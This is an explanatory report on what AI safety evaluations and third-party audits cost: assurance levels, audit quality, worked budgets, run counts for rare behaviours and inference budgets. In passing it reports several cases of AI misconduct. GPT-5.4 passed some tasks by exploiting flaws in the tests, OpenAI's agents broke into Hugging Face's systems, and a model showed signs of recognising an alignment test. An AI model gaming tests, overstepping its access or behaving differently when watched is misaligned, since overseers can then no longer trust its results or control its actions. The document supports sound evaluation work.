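# Budgets, fees and deadlines for AI safety evaluations and third-party audits

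## What a safety evaluation or audit buys

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards around it hold. Developers run these tests before they release a model or use it internally, so the tests are often called pre-deployment evaluations. Developers worry mainly that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or that it could deceive the people in charge of it. They do much of the testing themselves, but for some of it they bring in outside organisations (assessors) or give a government institute access to the model. A third-party audit is broader. An outside body checks the developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information.

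Each engagement, or commissioned piece of work, has its own scope, fee and schedule. Besides the fee, the assessor needs access to the model, information about how the developer built and tested it, and enough time. Outside evaluators often get too little of all three, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

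### What a buyer can commission

The most familiar purchase is a capability test, in which the assessor gives the model its own set of tasks and reports how well the model does. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside teams tested whether it could work autonomously for long stretches, deceive, plan biology laboratory work and hack. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company had to supply early versions of the model, including some with fewer safeguards so that testers could see the underlying ability, and, for several assessors, the model's written-out reasoning. The assessor's own labour goes into the tasks and into elicitation, which means drawing out the strongest performance a model is capable of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst result an evaluation finds is only a lower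 bound on the harm a system could do. If an evaluation finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have run out of time.

A safeguard test assumes that the model has a harmful ability and checks how well the defences prevent its misuse. Testers pose as malicious users and try to get a harmful answer past the model's refusals and the filters around it. This work, often called red teaming, takes skilled attackers' time and produces a list of successful attacks, which the developer can use to repair the defences. An easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but little can be concluded from a failed attempt, since a real attacker may have more money and patience. Most such tests also cover only one system at a time. Brundage and colleagues found comparatively little testing of whether an attacker could split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them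 over several accounts.

Sometimes it is better to buy a review of tests the developer has already run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, distinguishes between repeating a developer's tests, examining their design, and checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. Repeating tests takes time and computing power, while the other two mostly require documents and expert judgement. OpenAI bought such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) it published for anyone to download and modify. The company had retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, to estimate the worst an outsider might do. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with assessors, changed the experiment in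 response to their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This kind of review can show that a test measures the wrong thing, but it will usually miss mistakes made while running the test.

Expert probing pays for specialists' time and judgement. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to work through biological scenarios they devised, using a version of the model that answers any request, including harmful ones. The specialists then scored how much its guidance would have helped someone like themselves and how much it would have helped a novice. The result is a set of structured opinions that describe in detail where the model was useful. They are weaker evidence on the most important question, how much the model would help a novice, because the experts estimate that gain without watching a novice try.

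A post on the forum LessWrong, *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, argues that producing evidence and judging it are separate skills, and that much of the literature, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, conflates them. In its example, the security specialists who try to break into a company's systems need not work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment. A buyer who accepts the argument would hire a testing laboratory to run tests and someone else to review the developer's reasoning.

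An audit of the whole organisation covers most of the above, as well as the company itself. Auditors read internal safety documents and records of decisions, ask how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues argue for this breadth because a correct finding about one product can give a misleading picture of the company that makes it. A developer may tightly control its public model while its employees use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Or it may guard the public service well but leave the weights exposed to theft, which would give a thief the model without the safeguards. The auditors produce a report that states its scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and how much confidence the reader should place in them.

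According to the same paper, nobody had carried out an audit that met this full description by the end of 2025. The closest thing since then is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work in the developer's offices with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two, neither of which came close to examining a whole company. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a non-profit assessor, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and the incident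 was so large that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, since an "audit" can take anywhere from three weeks to several years. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months examining one system, mostly through the ordinary API, and take most of the developer's statements on trust. At level 2, they work for months, see part of the model's inner workings, interview staff in several departments and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. A level 3 audit lasts several years and gives auditors full access to the models and authority to investigate anything. Level 4 is continuous and should catch a developer that is actively trying to cheat.

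Each level costs more than the last because the auditors check more of the company's claims themselves. The paper estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 engagement, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, though its authors call these figures very uncertain. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for every developer near the frontier and level 2 as an early goal for the leaders. In January 2026 it described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible. Several of its authors work for assessors, which would gain from a larger market, but they are also among the few people who know what such work costs.

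### Audit quality

Price measures what goes into an audit. For what comes out, the standard definition is from accounting. Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), defined quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. That is a product of two probabilities:

audit quality = (chance of finding the problem) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

To illustrate the two factors, suppose a model has one serious flaw, and each staff-day (one person working for one day) gives the assessor an independent 4% chance of finding it. The chance of finding it within *n* staff-days is then 1 − 0.96ⁿ. Suppose also that an assessor with nothing to fear from the developer reports 90% of its findings, while one that depends on the developer for its next contract reports 50%.

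| Staff-days | Chance of finding the flaw | Quality, independent assessor | Quality, dependent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Each extra staff-day raises the first factor by less than the one before and does not change the second. The dependent assessor therefore cannot get above 0.50, and with 80 staff-days it still does slightly worse than the independent one with 20. But even an assessor with perfect integrity needs enough time to find a flaw before it can report it.

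In practice the factors affect one another. An assessor short of time may leave an odd result out of the report because it couldn't confirm it. An assessor anxious to keep a client may avoid tests that could embarrass that client. Even an unpaid assessor depends on the developer, because it needs permission to test the next model.

Reporting in AI also has two stages, which DeAngelo's formula treats as one. The assessor tells the developer, and then somebody tells the public. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published give the company the right to review and approve what its assessors publish about unreleased models, so a finding can reach the developer but not the public. That may satisfy a developer who wanted to know what to fix, but it doesn't help a government or customer decide whether to trust the product.

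### Who does the work

Developers' own teams do most of the testing that developers disclose. The best count is in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study that traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards (the reports that developers issue alongside new models) to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it found, 68% were internal. Others ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same few outside organisations recur across developers, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate.

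The study can count only what developers, assessors and funders disclose, and some disclose little. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. A count of evaluations also does not measure effort, since a brief benchmark run and a month of expert work each add one to the total. The 68% therefore fairly describes what system cards contain, but it would be a poor estimate of how developers divide their testing budgets.

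*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that developers' own reporting of evaluations for other kinds of harm, such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental damage, was sparse and often superficial. It looked for such evaluations in 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside sources.

The best-known outside specialists are small non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. Commercial firms compete for some of the same work, and in September 2026 the consulting company Accenture agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Governments also run their own institutes, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent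 Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

The field is tiny. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that it had a few hundred full-time employees working specifically on frontier AI, including between 21 and 50 people at METR and more than 100 technical staff at the British institute. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, speaks of a few dozen organisations worldwide. These figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because one counts people and the other counts organisations.

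### What financial audits can teach

There is almost no data on what happens when the buyer of an AI safety evaluation or audit cuts the fee or shortens the schedule, because few have been done and most of their terms are confidential. Financial auditing has decades of records on fees, hours and failures, and its basic arrangement resembles that of AI audits. An outside examiner reads confidential material, reports to people who cannot see it, and commonly takes its fee from the company it examines. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues treat the case as a warning of how such revenue can compromise an auditor. They also note that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, even after more than a century of practice.

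The comparison with financial auditing is weak in several ways. Financial auditors follow detailed rules about what counts as sufficient evidence, but AI assessors have no settled equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that without technical standards it is hard to compare different assessors' results. Developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify the way an auditor verifies a figure in the accounts. There are also so few AI assessors that findings about competition among thousands of accounting firms may not apply to them.

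A developer may also change a model's instructions, filters or tools at any time, whereas the accounts for a closed financial year stay the same while an auditor reads them. A conclusion that was accurate on the day of the evaluation can therefore mislead within days or weeks. For this reason, the British institute UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to the version and setting that the assessor examined, and having an assessor look again after an update.

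Despite these differences, accountants and AI testers probably respond in similar ways to having too few paid hours or depending heavily on one client's fees. The direction of an effect measured in accounting is therefore a reasonable first guess for AI, but its size is not. A fee or number of hours that was enough to audit a set of annual accounts can't be used to estimate what auditing a model requires, especially when the developer may replace the model before the next audit is due.

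## Estimating the cost of an evaluation

An assessor therefore has to build its budget by listing the tasks, guessing the hours, computing and outside help each one needs, and pricing them. The table shows such a budget for an invented capability test by a team of six. All its numbers are assumptions, though most can be compared with costs that testers published in 2025 and 2026.

| Line | Assumed quantity | Cost |
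|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 people for 8 weeks: 240 staff-days at $1,500 | $360,000 |
| Model runs | 3,000 at $40 | $120,000 |
| Outside experts | 400 hours at $150 | $60,000 |
| Security and infrastructure | lump sum | $40,000 |
| Subtotal | | $580,000 |
| Contingency | 15% of the subtotal | $87,000 |
| Total | | $667,000 |

The total is a little above the range that Brundage and colleagues give for a level 1 audit.

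### Staff time

At about 220 working days a year, $1,500 a day comes to $330,000 per person. That has to cover benefits, management and office costs as well as pay, so it is low for the best-paid assessors. In 2026 METR advertised a research post with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and its 2025 advertisement for a *Senior Software Engineer* offered $240,558 to $318,138. METR reports that soaring pay at AI companies, which compete for the same people, limits its hiring. The British institute pays much less. Its *Research Engineer* advertisement gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. A budget based on salaries alone would omit that contribution, which is about £11,500 a year at the lowest grade. Staff also train, take leave and wait for access, so an assessor that expects to bill every working day will lose money.

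Suppose the team spends 20 of its 240 days on scoping, 80 on building tasks and test environments, 50 on elicitation, 15 on running the tests, 45 on reading the results, and 30 on the report and the developer's review of it.

Scoping settles which claim the test should support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between testing what a model can do at its best, testing safeguards and comparing models, and recommends a different harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) for each. A buyer who orders a comparison and later asks how dangerous the model could be has in effect ordered a second test. An estimate can also easily miss the unpaid days the assessor spends writing proposals and negotiating access before anyone signs a contract.

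The cost of building an evaluation depends mostly on how long and realistic the tasks are. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design machine-learning experiments, took 30 hours to design and implement. At that rate, 80 staff-days would produce about 21 tasks. Budgets often leave out the cost of checking the tasks. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work such as consulting, banking and law, experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them, a fifth of the set, from scratch. One in ten of these had a minor fault. The experts needed 1.37 hours per task on average, so the check took about 130 hours, which would cost almost $20,000 at the example's rate.

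An assessor can always spend more on elicitation, but the results may not improve. Jaffe and Sherburn tried making one model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised the total cost of its runs by 53%. The model seemed to use its experimental computing 1.38 times as efficiently, but the margin of error, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. A more expensive setup can also do worse. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, cites a web-browsing benchmark on which one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. Assessors can't know in advance whether a more expensive setup will do better, so the budget for model runs has to include trial runs that never appear in the published results.

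After the runs, somebody has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. With 45 staff-days for 3,000 transcripts, the team has about seven minutes for each. If a proper reading takes half an hour, the team can read about a quarter of them in that time.

Skipping this work can change the result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take a human roughly that long. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

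Jaffe and Sherburn saved labour by having an AI model audit every run and checking by hand only what it flagged. That is probably the only practical way to cover thousands of long transcripts, but people then never see the problems the AI auditor misses. Automated grading can also be expensive. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate research papers, grading one attempt with a small model costs $66. A stronger grader would cost about $830, twice the $400 or so it takes to produce the attempt.

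The report takes longer when there is more confidential material to remove and when more people can ask for changes. In its playbook, OpenAI asks assessors to report the harness, the compute and time allowed, the number of attempts and the checks for cheating. The team needs to record all of these from the first run. Assessors may budget for writing the report but forget the time needed to respond to comments. At least one person who knows the data has to stay available until the developer finishes its review.

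### Model runs

The $40 per run is the least certain figure in the example, because the cost of a run depends on how long the model works. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. Opus 5.5 cost Jaffe and Sherburn an average of $282 per attempt, including the rented processor. At those prices, 3,000 runs would cost about $5,500 or $846,000. The Decoder describes a much higher limit in a METR experiment, which allowed each of six models up to $10,000 for the single task of speeding up the training of a small language model.

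Published prices are easy to misread because a "run" may mean one attempt at one task or a pass through a whole benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 runs from the same leaderboard at about $46,000, or $190 each, where each run covers a whole benchmark.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the non-profit research group Epoch AI, gives unusually complete cost figures for a mathematics benchmark. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check, and it gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A full pass therefore costs at most $20,400. GPT-6 Astra's pass cost roughly $20,000, because the model solved two problems and ran out of budget on the rest.

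Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more problems. The cheapest successful attempts at the five solved problems cost about $1,600 in total, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. An assessor that based its budget on the cost of successful attempts would run out of money long before it had a successful attempt at every problem.

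The other prices below come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

| What the price covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini: one agent, 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA: one agent, all of a set of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench: one agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench: one agent, 20 research papers | $9,500 |
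| FrontierMath Erdős: one model, 68 problems | $20,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard: 9 models, 9 benchmarks | $40,000 |

The ranges are wide mostly because evaluations differ in the price of the model, the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes and the design of the harness. Repeating an evaluation multiplies the whole cost, so eight runs would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. How many runs are worth paying for depends on how precise the result has to be.

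A few days of engineering before the main runs can save a lot of money. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn slightly changed their harness so that it could reuse text the model had already processed. This cut charges for the model under test to about a fifth without changing its measured performance.

### Experts and human baselines

Outside experts have two main jobs, judging the model's answers and attempting the tasks themselves to provide a human baseline, which is a score or time to compare with the model's. Suppose each job takes 200 of the 400 hours in the example.

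Hourly rates for human experts vary widely. For *ABC-Bench*, a test of biology skills relevant to biosecurity, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid experienced biologists $200 per finished task, with a limit of five hours. The biologists spent 175 hours in all, and the paper reports scores for 34 submissions, so the pay was roughly $40 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate for their machine-learning experts at $119 an hour.

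Paying participants too little can bias a study's results. In a follow-up to its study of how much AI speeds up programmers, METR (2026) cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Many developers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the study lost the people and tasks AI probably helped most. METR thinks the lower pay contributed, but attributes most of the problem to developers' growing reliance on AI. If so, restoring the old rate would solve only part of it.

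Failed attempts cost money too. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 human attempts, of which 495 succeeded. It used only the successes to estimate how long tasks take, so each usable completion time required about one and a half attempts. At that rate, the 200 hours in the example would cover 40 attempts at a five-hour task and yield about 27 usable times.

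Longer tasks quickly use up the budget. An expert attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks cost $9,123 on average, including computing, so the example's $60,000 would cover only six attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Someone also has to check that the experts aren't using AI. Liu and colleagues did this by using screenshots from the freelancing platform Upwork and comparing submissions with answers from AI models.

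### Security, infrastructure and prizes

The $40,000 for security is meant for an assessor that already has most of the security it needs. A job-board copy of METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* lists pay of $328,000 to $579,000 a year, so $40,000 would employ one such engineer for about four to six weeks. Access to unreleased models, model weights or dangerous biological answers raises the cost, because the assessor has to protect them from theft. Much of that protection has to stay in place between engagements, when no client is paying for it.

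Test environments also have to contain the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes running each attempt in two sealed software containers with no network connection, one for the model and one for the program that checks its proofs. Since the model can't search the web, Epoch AI supplies an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An assessor that wants to isolate the model without handicapping it has to pay for substitutes like this library.

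A buyer can also pay for attacks on safeguards through a public contest, in which only the winners are paid. Weedon (2025) reports in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. That is three quarters of the example's total, and it excludes the cost of staff to run the contest and to sort and judge the entries.

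### Contingency and a change of model

A 15% contingency is modest. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected around 40% of runs. Repeating that share of 3,000 runs would cost $48,000, more than half of the $87,000 contingency. Models may also refuse a task, in which case the run costs money without measuring the ability. Opus 5.5 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, and three of the models that Liu and colleagues tested refused every version of a task about evading the screening of DNA orders.

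A new version of the model can add much more to the cost of an evaluation. Suppose the developer replaces the model at the end of week four, when the team has completed half the runs and the experts have spent 100 hours judging answers. The team can still use the tasks and human baselines, but it has to repeat the runs and the judging, and it needs two more weeks to adapt the elicitation and read the new transcripts.

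| Line | Original | Added by the new version | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $360,000 | 60 staff-days: $90,000 | $450,000 |
| Model runs | $120,000 | 1,500 runs: $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Experts | $60,000 | 100 hours: $15,000 | $75,000 |
| Security and infrastructure | $40,000 | 2 weeks: $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Subtotal | $580,000 | $175,000 | $755,000 |

The contingency would cover $87,000 of the extra work and leave $88,000 unfunded. If the assessor also wants to restore its 15% contingency, the total rises to about $868,000, or 30% above the original.

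That estimate depends on how much of the first month's work can be reused. If the new version behaves much like the old one, the team may only have to repeat the runs, at a cost of $60,000, which the contingency can cover. If none of the work is reusable, the team has to redo half the original work, and the total passes $1 million. The assessor probably won't know which case applies until it has tried the new model.

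### Building once and testing repeatedly

Tasks, test environments and human baselines are mainly one-off costs, while each new model adds costs for runs, elicitation and reading. Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks took about 240 hours to build, and 24 experts attempted them. If each expert made one attempt, and the builders' time cost the same $119 an hour, the one-off cost was about $250,000. Spread over the 20 models in the study, that is about $12,000 per model. Testing Opus 5.5 six times on the seven tasks it accepted also cost about $12,000.

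In the worked example, a second engagement could reuse the 80 staff-days of building and the 200 hours of human baselines. That work cost $150,000, so the repeat would cost about $495,000 including contingency. The saving is only about a quarter because most of the staff time goes into work that must be redone for each model.

Evaluation tasks also go out of date quickly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models did so well on even its newly expanded set of tasks that the set could barely measure further progress. METR expected to run the replacement on models over the following 6 to 18 months. FrontierMath Erdős is going out of date even faster. By 29 October 2026, two months after its announcement, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may learn those solutions in training. An assessor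 should therefore budget for building new tasks every year or so.

Some costs are falling. Researchers have found subsets of short-question tests that rank models in nearly the same order as the full tests, with 100 to 200 times less computing. For agent benchmarks, the best comparable reduction is only 2 to 3.5 times, and no general method exists for benchmarks that require the agent to train a model.

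The computing cost of each task is rising, largely because models can now work on much longer tasks. A Redwood Research blog post estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their ability for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Jaffe and Sherburn's figures of $282 and $9,123 also give a ratio of about 3%. If the ratio holds, human baselines will become the bigger problem. Each attempt at a 40-hour task would cost about $180 for a model and $6,000 for an expert paid $150 an hour.

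### Costs without an invoice

Some of the largest inputs may never appear in an assessor's accounts. Developers often provide free access to a model, or API credits, which are an allowance for using the model through the developer's paid software interface. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Few recipients put a value on such gifts. On its *Financial Transparency* page, however, MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, values its access to OpenAI's products at $120,000 in March 2026.

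If the developer in the example supplied the model runs for free, the assessor's budget, including contingency, would fall to $529,000, but the evaluation would use the same amount of computing. Another assessor repeating the work without free runs would need the full $667,000, so a report should give the value of free computing as well as the cash spent.

An unreleased model may have no price from which to calculate the cost of an evaluation. Epoch AI uses the standard API price if there is one. If not, it recalculates the cost once the developer publishes prices, and counts a problem as solved within budget only if the solution would have cost no more than $300. So the $220,000 for the Erdős attempts is best read as the value of the computing, which may differ from what Epoch AI paid.

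The developer's own staff time is easier to overlook. Its engineers set up accounts and fix access problems, and its researchers answer questions and review the draft. If this takes 30 staff-days at the assessor's rate, it adds $45,000 and brings the full cost of the example to $712,000. The same evaluation could therefore be reported as $529,000 or $712,000, depending on which costs are counted. Even the larger figure may be too low shortly before a release, when the engineers who know the model best have the least time to spare.

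Assessors sometimes subsidise developers, too. An assessor that charges less than its costs has to cover the difference, often with donations. Epoch AI says on its *Funders* page that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid this. Donors also pay for computing directly. In July 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for its computing budget, and at list prices the Erdős attempts alone would have used more than a third of that amount.

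## Deciding how much testing is enough

The worked budget pays for 3,000 model runs, which may be too few or too many depending on what the assessor is looking for. An assessor looking for an occasional behaviour, such as an agent deleting files it was told to leave alone, can use simple probability to work out how many runs are needed. When a test measures a skill, such as breaking into a network, the length of each run can matter more than the number of runs.

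### Rare behaviours

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run. One run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the behaviour occurs in 1 run in 1,000 on average, 1,000 runs give a 63% chance of seeing it, 1,500 give 78% and 3,000 give 95%. At the example's $40 per run, the first $60,000 buys a 78% chance of detecting the behaviour, and another $60,000 adds only 17 percentage points.

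Usually the assessor doesn't know *p* and has to work backwards from a clean result. By convention, the assessor finds the largest *p* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. This value is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in no more than 1 run in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that still allows for up to 1,000 occurrences a day.

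*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many runs are needed for a 95% chance of catching rarer behaviours. The costs below are those numbers multiplied by the example's $40.

| Behaviour occurs in 1 run in | Runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 299 | $12,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | $120,000 |
| 10,000 | 29,956 | $1.2 million |
| 100,000 | 299,572 | $12 million |

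The eight public test sets in Kaur's study have at most 2,100 prompts each. Kaur concludes that such sets are large enough to test for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Even these numbers hold only if the runs are independent, the tasks realistic and the scoring reliable. Test builders often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per template and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 3,000 runs come from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The runs then carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 behaviour drops from 95% to just under 60%. Similarly, Kaur counts an expert attack of a hundred messages,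 each building on the last reply, as one trial.

An assessor has to divide its money between building new tasks, which is expensive, and running the same prompts many times, which is cheap but adds less information. It still needs the repeated runs because a few samples can underestimate how often a model fails. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small model's estimated failure rate on fixed prompts was near zero after a few samples and settled at a higher level only after many more. Some safety tests take hundreds of samples per prompt, but even that is probably too few, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

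If the tasks are unrealistic, even many clean runs may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. However, the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send than those ordinary users' queries are. A model may also notice that it is being tested. When the assessor Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered correctly, but OpenAI says that 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, running the same test more times will not correct the error.

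If the grader recognises only 80% of real occurrences, the chance of detection in 3,000 runs falls from 95% to 91%, and the assessor needs about 750 more runs to restore it. False alarms can cost more than missed cases. If the grader wrongly flags one clean run in 200, someone has to read about 15 false alarms in 3,000 runs, along with about three real cases.

When the behaviour is very rare, better attackers may be more useful than extra runs. Kaur gives an invented example of an attack team that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. An assessor using a fixed set of prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 clean results to get as much evidence. But the assessor can learn the team's success rate only by testing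 the team on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

Statistical methods may also reduce the number of test runs needed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts rare behaviours by extrapolating from the prompts most likely to provoke them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing, but its estimates hold only for the mix of prompts it assumes.

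### Capability tests and the inference budget

No number of runs will reveal an ability if every run stops too early. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, none of the models tested could finish the attack with an inference budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, the chance of success on each run, *p*, was effectively zero, so evaluators would have learned no more from 3,000 runs than from ten.

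OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's cyber-range evaluation, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. The figure is presumably relative to the score at 10 million, and since it is a maximum, most models will have gained less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by UK AISI staff, gives details for the cyber range The Last Ones, but does not include the 59% figure. It covers five models released between September 2025 and April 2026, with five runs each and up to 100 million tokens per run. Three models were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because the task was too hard for it. The newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off with most of the attack complete.

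Long runs leave less money for repeats. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so these two results alone can't show that the later version is better.

The same happens on shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens therefore raises it about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, but uses five times as many extra tokens.

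A fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take people roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take people roughly 14 hours. A government that saw only the first figure would badly underestimate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

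Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues raised the usual limits on five benchmarks and averaged the gains over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
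| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. Gains in programming were small partly because the limits were already high. HealthBench's usual limit, by contrast, is very small, yet raising it more than 600-fold barely changed the results. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

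Tokens are only one part of elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, which raised the share of questions they eventually solved by 9.3 points. When the models were also told whether each answer was right, the gain was 25.2 points. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but much less so for advice on an open-ended question. The harness matters too. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness summarised earlier work as the record grew too long. An assessor that spends its whole budget on tokens and none on the harness may therefore get a low score from a capable model.

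If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the model could have done more with a larger budget, and the result is a lower bound on its ability. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining slope as

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

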